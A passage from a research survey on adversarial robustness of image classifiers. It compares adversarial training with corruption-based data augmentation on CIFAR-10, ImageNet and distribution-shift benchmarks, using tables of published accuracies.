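At the usual perturbation budgets, adversarial training also lowers accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but leaves it higher than that of ordinary networks with similar standard accuracy. The ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255 averages 32.4% on the corruptions that Taori and colleagues used, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A small ordinary ShuffleNet, whose standard accuracy of 60.6% is similar to the adversarially trained model's, averages only 23.6% on the same corruptions.

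In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) looked at raw accuracy and concluded that resistance to attack does not imply resistance to corruption. Their adversarially trained ImageNet model did slightly worse than an ordinary one on JPEG compression and elastic distortion, and much worse on other corruptions. These results seemed to contradict the gains Ford and colleagues had measured on CIFAR-10.

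Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that earlier researchers had simply taken models trained to resist attacks and never adjusted the budget. They trained ResNet-18s at a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.6%, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the customary 8/255 gave 73.8%. The L2 results, broken down by corruption, show how uneven the effect is:

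| Corruption (CIFAR-10-C) | No attack | L2 budget 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
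| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Like Yi and colleagues, Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall at large budgets to the loss of clean accuracy. The model most resistant to attacks is therefore not the best on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like the one Ford and colleagues described for noise may explain why the gains extend far beyond the training budget.

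Adversarial training did better than adding Gaussian noise to every training picture, which gave 80.5% accuracy. Noise of a fixed strength puts nearly all the altered pictures at about the same distance from the originals, and the noise-trained network's loss was lowest near that noise level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training allows changes of any size up to the attacker's budget, and the network trained that way showed no such dip. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed the problem and raised the noise-trained network to 85.0%, though noise is one of the test corruptions.

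The benefit of a small perturbation budget nearly disappears on larger images. When Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% with standard training to 47.7% with L-infinity adversarial training and 48.4% with L2. Adversarial training at these budgets did not help with renditions, and all three models scored 33.2% on the matching classes of ImageNet-R. The large gains on renditions came from networks trained to resist much stronger attacks, so the best budget for one shift may be useless for another.

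AdvProp has the best results on full-size pictures. In the seven pairs of EfficientNets, it raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures every time, by 1.7 to 6.2 points, though it had barely changed $\rho$ on ImageNetV2. Its separate normalisation may not be the main reason, since Kireev and colleagues got 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C with AdvProp and 82.7% with plain L-infinity training. The two methods differed in which corruptions they handled well. AdvProp kept 88.2% accuracy in fog, almost as good as ordinary training, but reached only 77.0% under Gaussian noise.

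Researchers have more recently tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a network on clean pictures, L-infinity attacks and L2 attacks, and periodically averaged their parameters. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 77.8% on CIFAR-10-C, against 75.2% for plain adversarial training. One would expect this improvement if low clean accuracy limits accuracy on corrupted pictures. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it can't show whether either method does better than training without attacks.

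### Fog, contrast and spatial frequency

Adversarial training worsens performance on fog and contrast at every budget in the table. The same happens on ImageNet, where Hendrycks and colleagues express a model's error on each corruption as a percentage of AlexNet's. Adversarial training raised the relative error of their ResNet-50 from 66 to 118 on fog and from 71 to 111 on contrast, making it worse than AlexNet, a 2012 network, on both. On pixelation, its relative error fell slightly, from 77 to 72, even though the model lost 22 points of standard accuracy.

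One explanation uses spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of broad waves (low frequencies), which carry the overall layout of light and dark, and fine ones (high frequencies), which carry texture and sharp edges. Taori and colleagues found that PGD-trained models lost accuracy on low-frequency corruptions such as contrast, and they note that Yin and colleagues had observed the same thing in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

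A simple calculation suggests why this could happen. The L2 size of a change is the same whether one adds up squared pixel changes or squared wave strengths. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore erase any wave pattern of strength less than $\epsilon$. In ordinary photographs the fine ripples are mostly weak and the broad waves strong, so adversarial training should teach a network to distrust the ripples and depend on the broad waves. Such a network would lose little when noise, blur or compression spoils the fine detail. Lowering the contrast is different. It replaces a picture $x$ with average brightness $m$ by

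$$x' = m + c\,(x - m), \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

The change, $(c-1)(x-m)$, has the same mix of frequencies as the image, so most of it falls in the low frequencies that the network relies on after adversarial training.

The table mostly supports this. At moderate budgets, accuracy improves on noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, and falls on fog, which adds a smooth haze to the picture. Brightness fits less well. Adding roughly the same amount to every pixel is the lowest-frequency change possible, and in CIFAR-10-C it changes pictures about as much as fog does. Yet at a budget of 0.1 the network loses only 1.3 points on brightness, compared with 11 on fog.

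Fog and contrast corruptions shrink the differences between pixels, which brightness changes mostly don't do. If contrast falls to a quarter, a pattern that had four times the strength an attacker could erase becomes just weak enough to erase, and the network has learned to ignore patterns that weak. Yi and colleagues suspected something close to this. Frequency seems to explain where adversarial training helps better than it explains the failures on fog and contrast.

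Models that do unusually well on neighbouring video frames tend to do unusually badly in fog and low contrast, with correlation coefficients between −0.50 and −0.64 across the two video datasets. Adversarially trained models probably account for much of this pattern, since they show both traits.

### Changes of texture and changes of scene

Adversarial training helps most when a shift disturbs texture or fine detail but leaves the object's shape and setting recognisable. Renditions replace the texture, compression and noise damage the detail, and neighbouring video frames differ mostly by small movements and blur. The benefit is close to zero on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which bring new objects, scenes and viewpoints. This supports a narrower version of the fragile-features argument. Some of the features that attackers exploit seem to be the ones that fail in drawings, but they are mostly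 not the ones that fail in new photographs.

The benefit of adversarial training is less clear for real blur than for synthetic blur. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error on them from 58.7% to 71.6%. This 12.9-point increase is smaller than the 22.3-point increase on ordinary ImageNet, so the adversarially trained network may still have positive effective robustness. But the two increases aren't directly comparable, because the standard network already misclassified most of the blurry photographs and had less accuracy to lose, and because the blurry set covers only 100 classes.

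The evidence on changes of place and viewpoint is weaker than it seems. In another test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. Error roughly doubled, and augmentations that had helped on renditions, such as repainting training pictures in the style of artworks, made almost no difference. They found much the same when they varied the viewpoint and zoom in photographs of clothing. These results suggest that methods aimed at texture do little for such shifts, but neither experiment included an adversarially trained network. The evidence that adversarial training doesn't help with viewpoint therefore comes mainly from ObjectNet, which also changes the background, and from artificial rotations of small pictures.

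## Does resistance to attack survive a change of data?

Most robustness evaluations either attack a model on images like those it was trained on or test it on different kinds of images without an attack. A deployed model can face both at once, for instance if someone tampers with photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Adversarially trained models usually keep some of their resistance to attack in this situation, but they lose a lot of it. The models that resist best on familiar data mostly also resist best on new data.

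### Attacks on shifted pictures

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of this kind, on 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

Their 23 dataset shifts consist of 15 kinds of corruption and eight natural test sets, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet sets are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. On every set, they attacked each model with the norm and budget it had trained against. A model's robustness under dataset shift is the average of its mean robust accuracy on the corruptions and its mean robust accuracy on the natural sets, so synthetic corruptions make up half of the score.

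Each model needed 80 evaluations, which would have taken too long with AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack that is about 32 times faster. Its results differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.16 points on average.

Robust accuracy fell on the shifted images by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, 20 points for those trained against L2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops. The CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks lost 30 points in fog, 32 under reduced contrast and 38 on renditions.

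Li and colleagues also tested six attacks that the models had not trained against. Two use a larger budget or another norm, and the other four recolour the picture, bend it slightly, or limit the change by a measure of how different two pictures look to people. They ran these attacks only on the original pictures, so the results don't show how well the models resist them when the data changes too.

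### One model's numbers

The model with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a large WideResNet trained partly on pictures from an image generator.

| | Original pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| Correct under attack | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Share of correct answers that survive the attack | 75.9% | 58.4% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. If 75.9% of the correct answers had also survived attack on the shifted pictures, robust accuracy there would have been 57.7%. So about 13 of the 26 points lost come from ordinary mistakes on the new pictures. The other 13 are lost because the answers the model still gets right are easier for an attack to change.

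Even so, 44.4% is far above the robust accuracy of ordinary networks, which is almost zero on either kind of picture. The model also stayed ahead of weaker ones. The weakest model in the main CIFAR-10 table fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, a smaller drop in percentage points but a larger proportional drop.

### What the linear trend shows

For most shifts, a straight line through the models' robust accuracies on original and shifted pictures explains more than 90% of the variation. The published figures for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks imply this line for the overall score:

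$$\text{robust accuracy on shifted pictures} \approx 0.71 \times \text{robust accuracy on original pictures} - 5.2.$$

A model that scores ten points higher on the original images therefore tends to score about seven points higher on the shifted ones. Croce and colleagues had earlier found a clear positive correlation of this kind among the CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench, a much smaller set.

A good fit means that the ranking of models mostly carries over. It doesn't mean that little resistance is lost, because the points could lie on a perfect line even if every model lost most of its robust accuracy. It also tells us nothing about accuracy without an attack. Two models from the CIFAR-10 table show this:

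| Model | Robust, original | Robust, shifted | Unattacked, original | Unattacked, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (DDPM) | 66.2% | 42.7% | 88.7% | 70.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (DyART) | 64.7% | 39.6% | 93.6% | 77.2% |

The first model resists attacks better on both original and shifted pictures, but it is 6.6 points less accurate on unattacked shifted pictures. Across all the CIFAR-10 models, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on original pictures and unattacked accuracy on shifted ones. On ImageNet, they found only a weak correlation. They attribute this to differences in how much accuracy models trade for robustness, including many of the models they trained themselves. The trend is therefore compatible with the near-zero effective robustness of adversarially trained models on new photographs.

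The choice of models also affects how good the fit looks. Many of the networks that Li and colleagues trained were weaker than the published ones, which widened the range of scores. As they removed more of the weak models, the correlation fell considerably for noise, fog, contrast and renditions. For these shifts, the original ranking is less reliable among the best models, which are the ones people would want to choose between.

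The ranking of models by robust accuracy on the original images can fail badly when the data change. One published WideResNet had a respectable robust accuracy of 60.9% on those images but lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other networks trained with the same method did not have this problem. Models trained with AutoAugment, a popular data-augmentation scheme, did, and the cause is unknown.

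### Departures from the trend and the supposed ceiling

Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness to this setting by measuring how far a model's robust accuracy on shifted data lies above or below the line. Most techniques barely change this distance. In one comparison, extra synthetic training images raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on the shifted ones, but the distance above the line rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 points. A vision transformer was 1.5 points above the ImageNet line, while a ResNet-152 trained by the same group was 1.3 points below it. A model trained with variation regularisation, a penalty designed to defend against unfamiliar attacks, was also about 1.5 points above the line on CIFAR-10, but its standard accuracy was only 72.7%.

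The biggest departures from prediction occur under unfamiliar attacks. A method called hypersphere embedding averaged 46.2% over the six attacks, 16 points more than its ordinary robust accuracy predicted, yet on shifted data it was 0.7 points below the prediction. The 16-point gain may be overstated because the four attacks outside the Lp family may work badly on this model. Li and colleagues checked MM5 against AutoAttack, but for those four they relied on settings from earlier papers.

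*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposed a method aimed at unfamiliar attacks, which treats each type of attack as a separate source of data and trains the model to do equally well on all of them. In tests by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 26.2% on shifted data, compared with 30.2% for plain adversarial training. It also did slightly worse on the unfamiliar attacks.

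Li and colleagues then extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original pictures. On shifted data, its robust accuracy would be 66% for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks, 71% for CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks and 43% for ImageNet. They concluded that current methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift.

The conclusion is reasonable for models somewhat better than today's, but the ceilings depend on the choice of scale. Li and colleagues fitted raw percentages. On the logit scale that Taori and colleagues use, there would be no ceiling, because a line always predicts 100% on shifted pictures for a model with 100% robust accuracy. The scale makes little difference for a CIFAR-10 model with 80% robust accuracy. The raw line predicts 52% on shifted pictures, and a logit line through the strongest and weakest models in the main table predicts 54%.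 At 95% robust accuracy, the predictions are 63% and 79%.

Current models are well below that range. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26 to 64% for adversarially trained ImageNet models on the original images. The ImageNet line predicts that a model with 64% robust accuracy on those images would have only about 25% on shifted ones.

### New places, hospitals and recordings

Averages over many shifts can hide a nearly complete loss of resistance. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50s on a mix of clean and attacked pictures from several sources. They then attacked the models on pictures from a source left out of training, using AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

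| Data | Unattacked, familiar sources | Unattacked, new source | Attacked, familiar sources | Attacked, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 79.7% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
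| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

On images from new wildlife cameras, only about one in seven correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with nearly three in four on images from familiar cameras. On the tissue slides, ordinary accuracy fell by just 4 points at the new hospital, but robust accuracy fell by 22, so a hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would not notice the loss of robustness.

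Alhamoud and colleagues also tried TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of a picture. TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than the simpler method on all five datasets, on both familiar and new sources, but lower accuracy on unattacked pictures from the new source on four of the five. This agrees with the later, larger comparison's finding that better resistance on familiar data carries over to new data without making the model more accurate on unattacked new data.

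Visual difference between the old and new pictures is a poor guide to how much resistance to attack survives. Alhamoud and colleagues used a standard measure of visual distance on PACS and found that photographs were the furthest from the other three styles, yet the networks kept their certified robustness best on photographs. Certified robustness is a guarantee, here a statistical one, that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer.

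In a study of bird sounds, adversarial training seems to have been more useful as data augmentation than as a defence, which is almost the opposite of the usual result on photographs. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on soundscapes from unattended microphones. Adversarial training improved performance on unattacked soundscapes by up to 10.5% in relative terms. But when the soundscapes were attacked with changes a tenth as large as those used in training, the adversarially trained networks kept only 10 to 15% of their performance, compared with 2 to 3% for networks trained in the ordinary way. When the changes were half as large as those used in training, the adversarially trained networks kept none.

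### Attacks that start from unrelated pictures

All these tests use pictures that belong to one of the model's classes, but an attacker can use any picture. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) started from pictures outside those classes, such as random noise or photographs of other things, and altered them within the budget to make the model assign a class of the attacker's choice. Their main target was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

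| Starting pictures | Target class chosen at random | Target class the model finds least likely |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Sehwag and colleagues reported that attacks on unfamiliar images succeeded up to four times as often as attacks on familiar ones. That figure comes from attacks that used noise and aimed for a randomly chosen class. For unrelated photographs, the ratio was between 2 and 2.4, and when the target was the least likely class, attacks using noise succeeded hardly more often than attacks on familiar images. Attacks using handwritten digits succeeded less often than attacks on CIFAR-10's own images. But when a network was adversarially trained on digits, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the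 time on digits and more than 95% of the time on every other kind of image.

These success rates are not robust accuracies on shifted data, because a noise picture has no correct answer. A successful attack on a CIFAR-10 picture changes a correct answer that the model usually gave with confidence. Noise is probably easier to attack, since the network's average confidence was 0.52 on unaltered noise and 0.93 on its own test pictures. The result is still a security problem. Sehwag and colleagues used the same approach to make a commercial content filter classify harmless pictures as objectionable.

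Adversarial training covers only a small region around each training picture, so it gives no reason to expect resistance to attacks that start from noise. Provable defences have the same gap, because their guarantees apply only to the pictures for which they were computed. One remedy is to reject unfamiliar pictures, but detectors that did this well on unaltered pictures often failed on attacked ones. One detector missed 81.6% of the attacked internet photographs. L-infinity adversarial training can make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect even without an attack, as Croce and colleagues found when they used the confidence of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models to pick out unrelated pictures.

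Training on out-of-distribution pictures worked better. Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class and included 5,000 ImageNet pictures in the adversarial training, which cut the success rate of attacks started from ImageNet from 44.9% to 7.4%. The benefit extended to some kinds of picture they had left out of training. Researchers are still working on detectors that can withstand such attacks, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

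## Do models trained to withstand image corruptions withstand attacks?

Models trained to withstand image corruptions mostly do not withstand attacks. Training on randomly altered pictures can halve a network's errors on corrupted images and leave it almost as easy to attack as before. Training with Gaussian noise is a partial exception, as expected from Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise. The measurements date from 2020 and 2021 and nearly all concern convolutional networks, so they are weaker evidence about newer architectures.

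### Three ways to alter training pictures

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of pictures, usually flipped or cropped, under their original labels. AugMix (2019), DeepAugment (2020) and PixMix (2021), all from projects led by Dan Hendrycks, go much further. AugMix and DeepAugment exclude the ImageNet-C corruptions from their alterations, so a good score on ImageNet-C can't come from having trained on the test corruptions.

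Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, describe AugMix roughly as follows.

1. Copy the picture $x$ three times and pass each copy through its own chain $A_i$ of one to three simple operations, chosen at random. Examples are shifting the picture or posterising it (reducing the number of shades).
2. Average the three results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend that average with the original, using another random weight $m$:

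$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i A_i(x).$$

4. Add a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and its altered versions.

The consistency loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the class probabilities the network gives for the original image and two altered versions. It equals $\frac13\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the three distributions and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only when all three distributions are identical.

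DeepAugment replaces the simple operations with damaged neural networks. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced it in the same paper as ImageNet-R, used two image-to-image networks. One compresses images and the other raises their resolution, so both normally return something close to the input.

1. Distort the network's weights at random, for instance by setting some to zero or flipping their signs.
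2. Pass the picture through, distorting the internal signals at random layers on the way.
3. Save the output under the original label.
4. Train on the clean pictures together with the distorted set from each network.

The object stays recognisable in the distorted images, but its colours and textures change in ways that are hard to describe as a list of operations. The distorting network works even if it is untrained and has random weights.

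PixMix mixes training pictures with images that have a lot of structure and belong to no class. These images are 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate a particular neuron.

1. Start from the training picture, with a 50% chance of first applying one ordinary operation such as a rotation.
2. Draw a number of rounds between zero and four.
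3. In each round, take either a freshly altered copy of the original or an image from the mixing set, and blend it in by weighted addition or multiplication.
4. Keep the original label.

### A direct test

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct test in *PIXMIX*, because they measured corruption and attack errors on the same networks. They trained Wide ResNets and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. Mixup, one of the older methods compared, blends pairs of training images and their labels.

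| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 26.4% | 91.3% | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Mixup | 21.0% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 97.4% |
| AutoAugment | 22.2% | 95.1% | 47.0% | 98.1% |
| AugMix | 12.4% | 86.8% | 35.4% | 95.6% |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 82.1% | 30.5% | 92.9% |

Training methods that reduce errors on corrupted images can reduce errors under attack much less, or even increase them. On CIFAR-10, AugMix removes 53% of the errors on corrupted images but only 5% of the errors under attack. PixMix removes 64% and 10%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, AugMix's gain under attack is 1.2 points, or 0.9 using the baseline of 96.5% in the paper's summary table. Mixup and AutoAugment reduce errors on corrupted images but increase them under attack.

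The choice of mixing images matters more under attack than on corruptions. PixMix's attack error on CIFAR-100 is 95.5% with fractals alone and 91.5% with feature visualisations alone. The latter error fell to 90.6% when Hendrycks and colleagues computed the visualisations afresh for the network in training. A feature visualisation is made by adjusting an image to raise a neuron's response, which is similar to what a gradient attack does. This similarity might be why mixing in feature visualisations helps a little, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

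Hendrycks and colleagues ran AugMix without its consistency loss, because the loss at least triples the memory needed for each batch. Their results could therefore understate how much AugMix helps against attacks, because the loss resembles the penalty in TRADES, except that TRADES compares the clean picture with an attacked copy and AugMix compares it with randomly altered ones. The omission probably doesn't make a large difference, though, since Taori and colleagues tested a network from AugMix's own developers, presumably trained with the full loss, and its gain under attack was also about five points.

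On ImageNet, they left the attack results out of their tables because accuracy fell to zero for every method tested. They must mean every method in the main comparison, since the appendix includes two adversarially trained networks. A budget of 2/255 allows a much larger total change on ImageNet because each picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR picture. Changing every value by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 3.04 on ImageNet, compared with 0.43 on CIFAR.

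### A stronger attack on the same methods

The attack errors in the PixMix comparison may be too low, because twenty steps of PGD can miss errors. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack and a further attack that tries several target classes. Their comparison also included DeepAugment and adversarial training. The first two columns are error rates and the last three are accuracies under attack.

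| Training (ResNet-50) | Error, all corruptions | Error, noise corruptions | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.4% | 43.0% | 17.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 12.3% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepAugment | 11.9% | 12.9% | 60.2% | 23.6% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 8.8% | 62.8% | 23.2% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 23.6% | 20.6% | 82.3% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
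| Adversarial, L2 | 17.4% | 13.9% | 86.0% | 79.8% | 67.1% |

Corruption training helps substantially at the smallest attack budget. When an attack can change every colour value by one step, a network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix keeps 63% accuracy, compared with 17% for an ordinarily trained network. The benefit shrinks quickly as the budget grows and almost disappears at an L2 budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained networks lose far less accuracy as the budget grows.

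Networks trained with AugMix and with L-infinity adversarial training have nearly the same error on noisy images (21.1% and 20.6%), but under attack at 2/255 the AugMix network is 7% accurate and the adversarially trained network is 78% accurate. This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' inequality, which sets only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

### How 34% can be compatible with zero

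The 204-model comparison by Taori and colleagues seems to contradict the report of zero accuracy on ImageNet. In it, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an average accuracy of 33.73% under attack. The last column below is average accuracy under attack divided by standard accuracy.

| ResNet-50 training | Standard accuracy | Average on corruptions | Average under PGD | Share kept under PGD |
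|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 41.59% | 21.24% | 28% |
| AugMix | 77.54% | 50.78% | 26.01% | 34% |
| DeepAugment | 76.66% | 53.91% | 29.65% | 39% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82% | 58.29% | 33.73% | 44% |
| Four corruptions, including noise | 72.72% | 51.80% | 22.91% | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 73.63% | 41.76% | 38.34% | 52% |
| Gaussian noise | 72.97% | 45.56% | 43.88% | 60% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.42% | 32.37% | about 60% | about 96% |

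The PGD column averages the results of four attacks of very different strengths, and Taori and colleagues warn that it does not represent a worst-case attacker. The weakest attack can change an image by an L2 distance of at most 0.1. The strongest has an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which allows an L2 distance of up to 3.04, about 30 times as large.

An average of 33.73% needs only 45% accuracy on the three weaker attacks if accuracy on the strongest is zero. Calian and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that this is roughly what happens. Their network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 0.01% accurate at L-infinity 2/255 but 16% accurate at L2 0.5. Its accuracy at the L2 budget was also hardly better than the 15% of an ordinary network, so the gains in the table probably come mainly from the very small budgets. (The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Calian and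 colleagues used smaller pictures, on which the same L2 budget does more damage.)

The adversarially trained network's average is only two or three points below its standard accuracy, so by the same arithmetic, even the strongest attack can't have lowered its accuracy by more than about ten points. At 2/255, the first network probably has no resistance, while this one keeps most of its accuracy. The figures of 34% and 60% don't show that difference without the breakdown by attack.

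### Why Gaussian noise is different

Training on Gaussian noise raises average accuracy under PGD from 21% to 44%, although it improves corruption accuracy by only four points. DeepAugment with AugMix adds nearly 17 points on corruptions and 12 under attack. Training on most other single corruptions doesn't improve attack resistance. With fog, contrast or motion blur, average accuracy under PGD is 15 to 17%, lower than with ordinary training.

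The likely reason is geometric. Posterising a picture or adding fog moves it a long way in a few particular directions, and a network can learn to tolerate those without changing its response to anything else. Gaussian noise moves the picture slightly in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, a lower error rate $\mu$ in noise of a given $\sigma$ means a more distant boundary, by Ford and colleagues' formula $d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. If training lowers the error rate at $\sigma$ = 0.25 from 30% to 1%, for example, the distance to the boundary grows from 0.13 to 0.58. The two L2 attacks can move the picture by only 0.1 and 0.5, but the strongest L-infinity attack, at 2/255, can move it by up to 3.04. Noise training should therefore raise the average considerably without giving much protection at 2/255.

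Training on JPEG compression gives the next-best result of the single corruptions, 38%. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so training on it probably makes a network rely less on the faint patterns that small attacks exploit. Like noise training, it lowers standard accuracy by about three points.

The result for the network trained on four corruptions is harder to explain. Its training mixed Gaussian noise with contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression, and so included both of the helpful corruptions. It beats the noise-trained network by six points on corrupted pictures, yet it scores 22.91% under attack, barely above an ordinary network. Some exposure to noise is therefore not enough to make a network withstand attacks. Each training picture received one randomly chosen corruption, so noise would have reached only about a quarter of them. Perhaps the network learned to handle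 noisy pictures as a separate case, without moving its decision boundaries around clean ones.

Three more noise-trained ResNet-50s in the comparison score even higher under PGD. The one trained with a noise level of 0.25 averages about 64% accuracy, more than the adversarially trained network. These three models come from randomised smoothing, a method that normally also adds fresh noise at test time and takes a majority vote over the predictions. Such randomness can cause a gradient attack to miss adversarial examples, so these figures may be much too high.

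Noise training also helps with corruptions that aren't noise. Rusak and colleagues developed a version called adversarial noise training, which learns the noise settings that reduce the network's performance most. Wang and colleagues compared it with AugMix on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, after removing the noise corruptions from the test. Accuracy on the remaining twelve corruptions was 24.4% with ordinary training, 35.3% with adversarial noise training and 37.6% with AugMix.

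### The dispute over natural shift

Even if corruption training does little to help models resist attacks, it might still help with natural shifts. Researchers disagreed about this in 2020. An early version of the 204-model study had concluded, mainly from results on ImageNetV2, that methods such as data augmentation don't significantly improve robustness to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R and DeepAugment partly in reply, and called their results clear evidence against that conclusion.

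The evidence on renditions is good. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary pictures of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so better standard accuracy can't explain the gain. On a set of real blurry photographs, error fell from 58.7% to 51.7%, and the methods ranked in much the same order as on ImageNet-C's artificial blur.

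Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison and confirmed the gain. Effective robustness on renditions was +10.2 for the ResNet-50 trained with both methods and +11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. But the same networks scored −0.08 and +0.25 on ImageNetV2, and Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported that accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 2.2% to 3.9%, and that DeepAugment increased the error on French shopfronts from 56.7% to 59.1%.

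So the two groups agree on most of the measurements. They differ over whether ImageNet-C is a good proxy for robustness in the real world. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it is, and the blurry photographs support them as far as blur goes. But those photographs are a natural version of something ImageNet-C already contains, so they can't show that the benchmark predicts performance on new scenes. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness on corruptions correlates with effective robustness as follows:

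| Natural test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |
| Anchor frames of the two video sets | 0.60 and 0.50 |

On ImageNet-R, the correlation rises to 0.76 among robustness methods other than adversarial training. The table also doesn't show a few stronger correlations with individual corruptions, but these need not be causal. For example, accuracy on brightened pictures correlates with ImageNetV2 at up to 0.56, yet a network trained on brightness changes has an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2.

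A network evidently doesn't have to withstand attacks to become much better at recognising drawings. Adversarial training also produces large effective robustness on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment and AugMix produce about half as much with almost no resistance to attacks of ordinary size. The gain from adversarial training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that resisting attacks and recognising drawings depend on the same features. The two kinds of training may both reduce reliance on texture and differ in what else they change.

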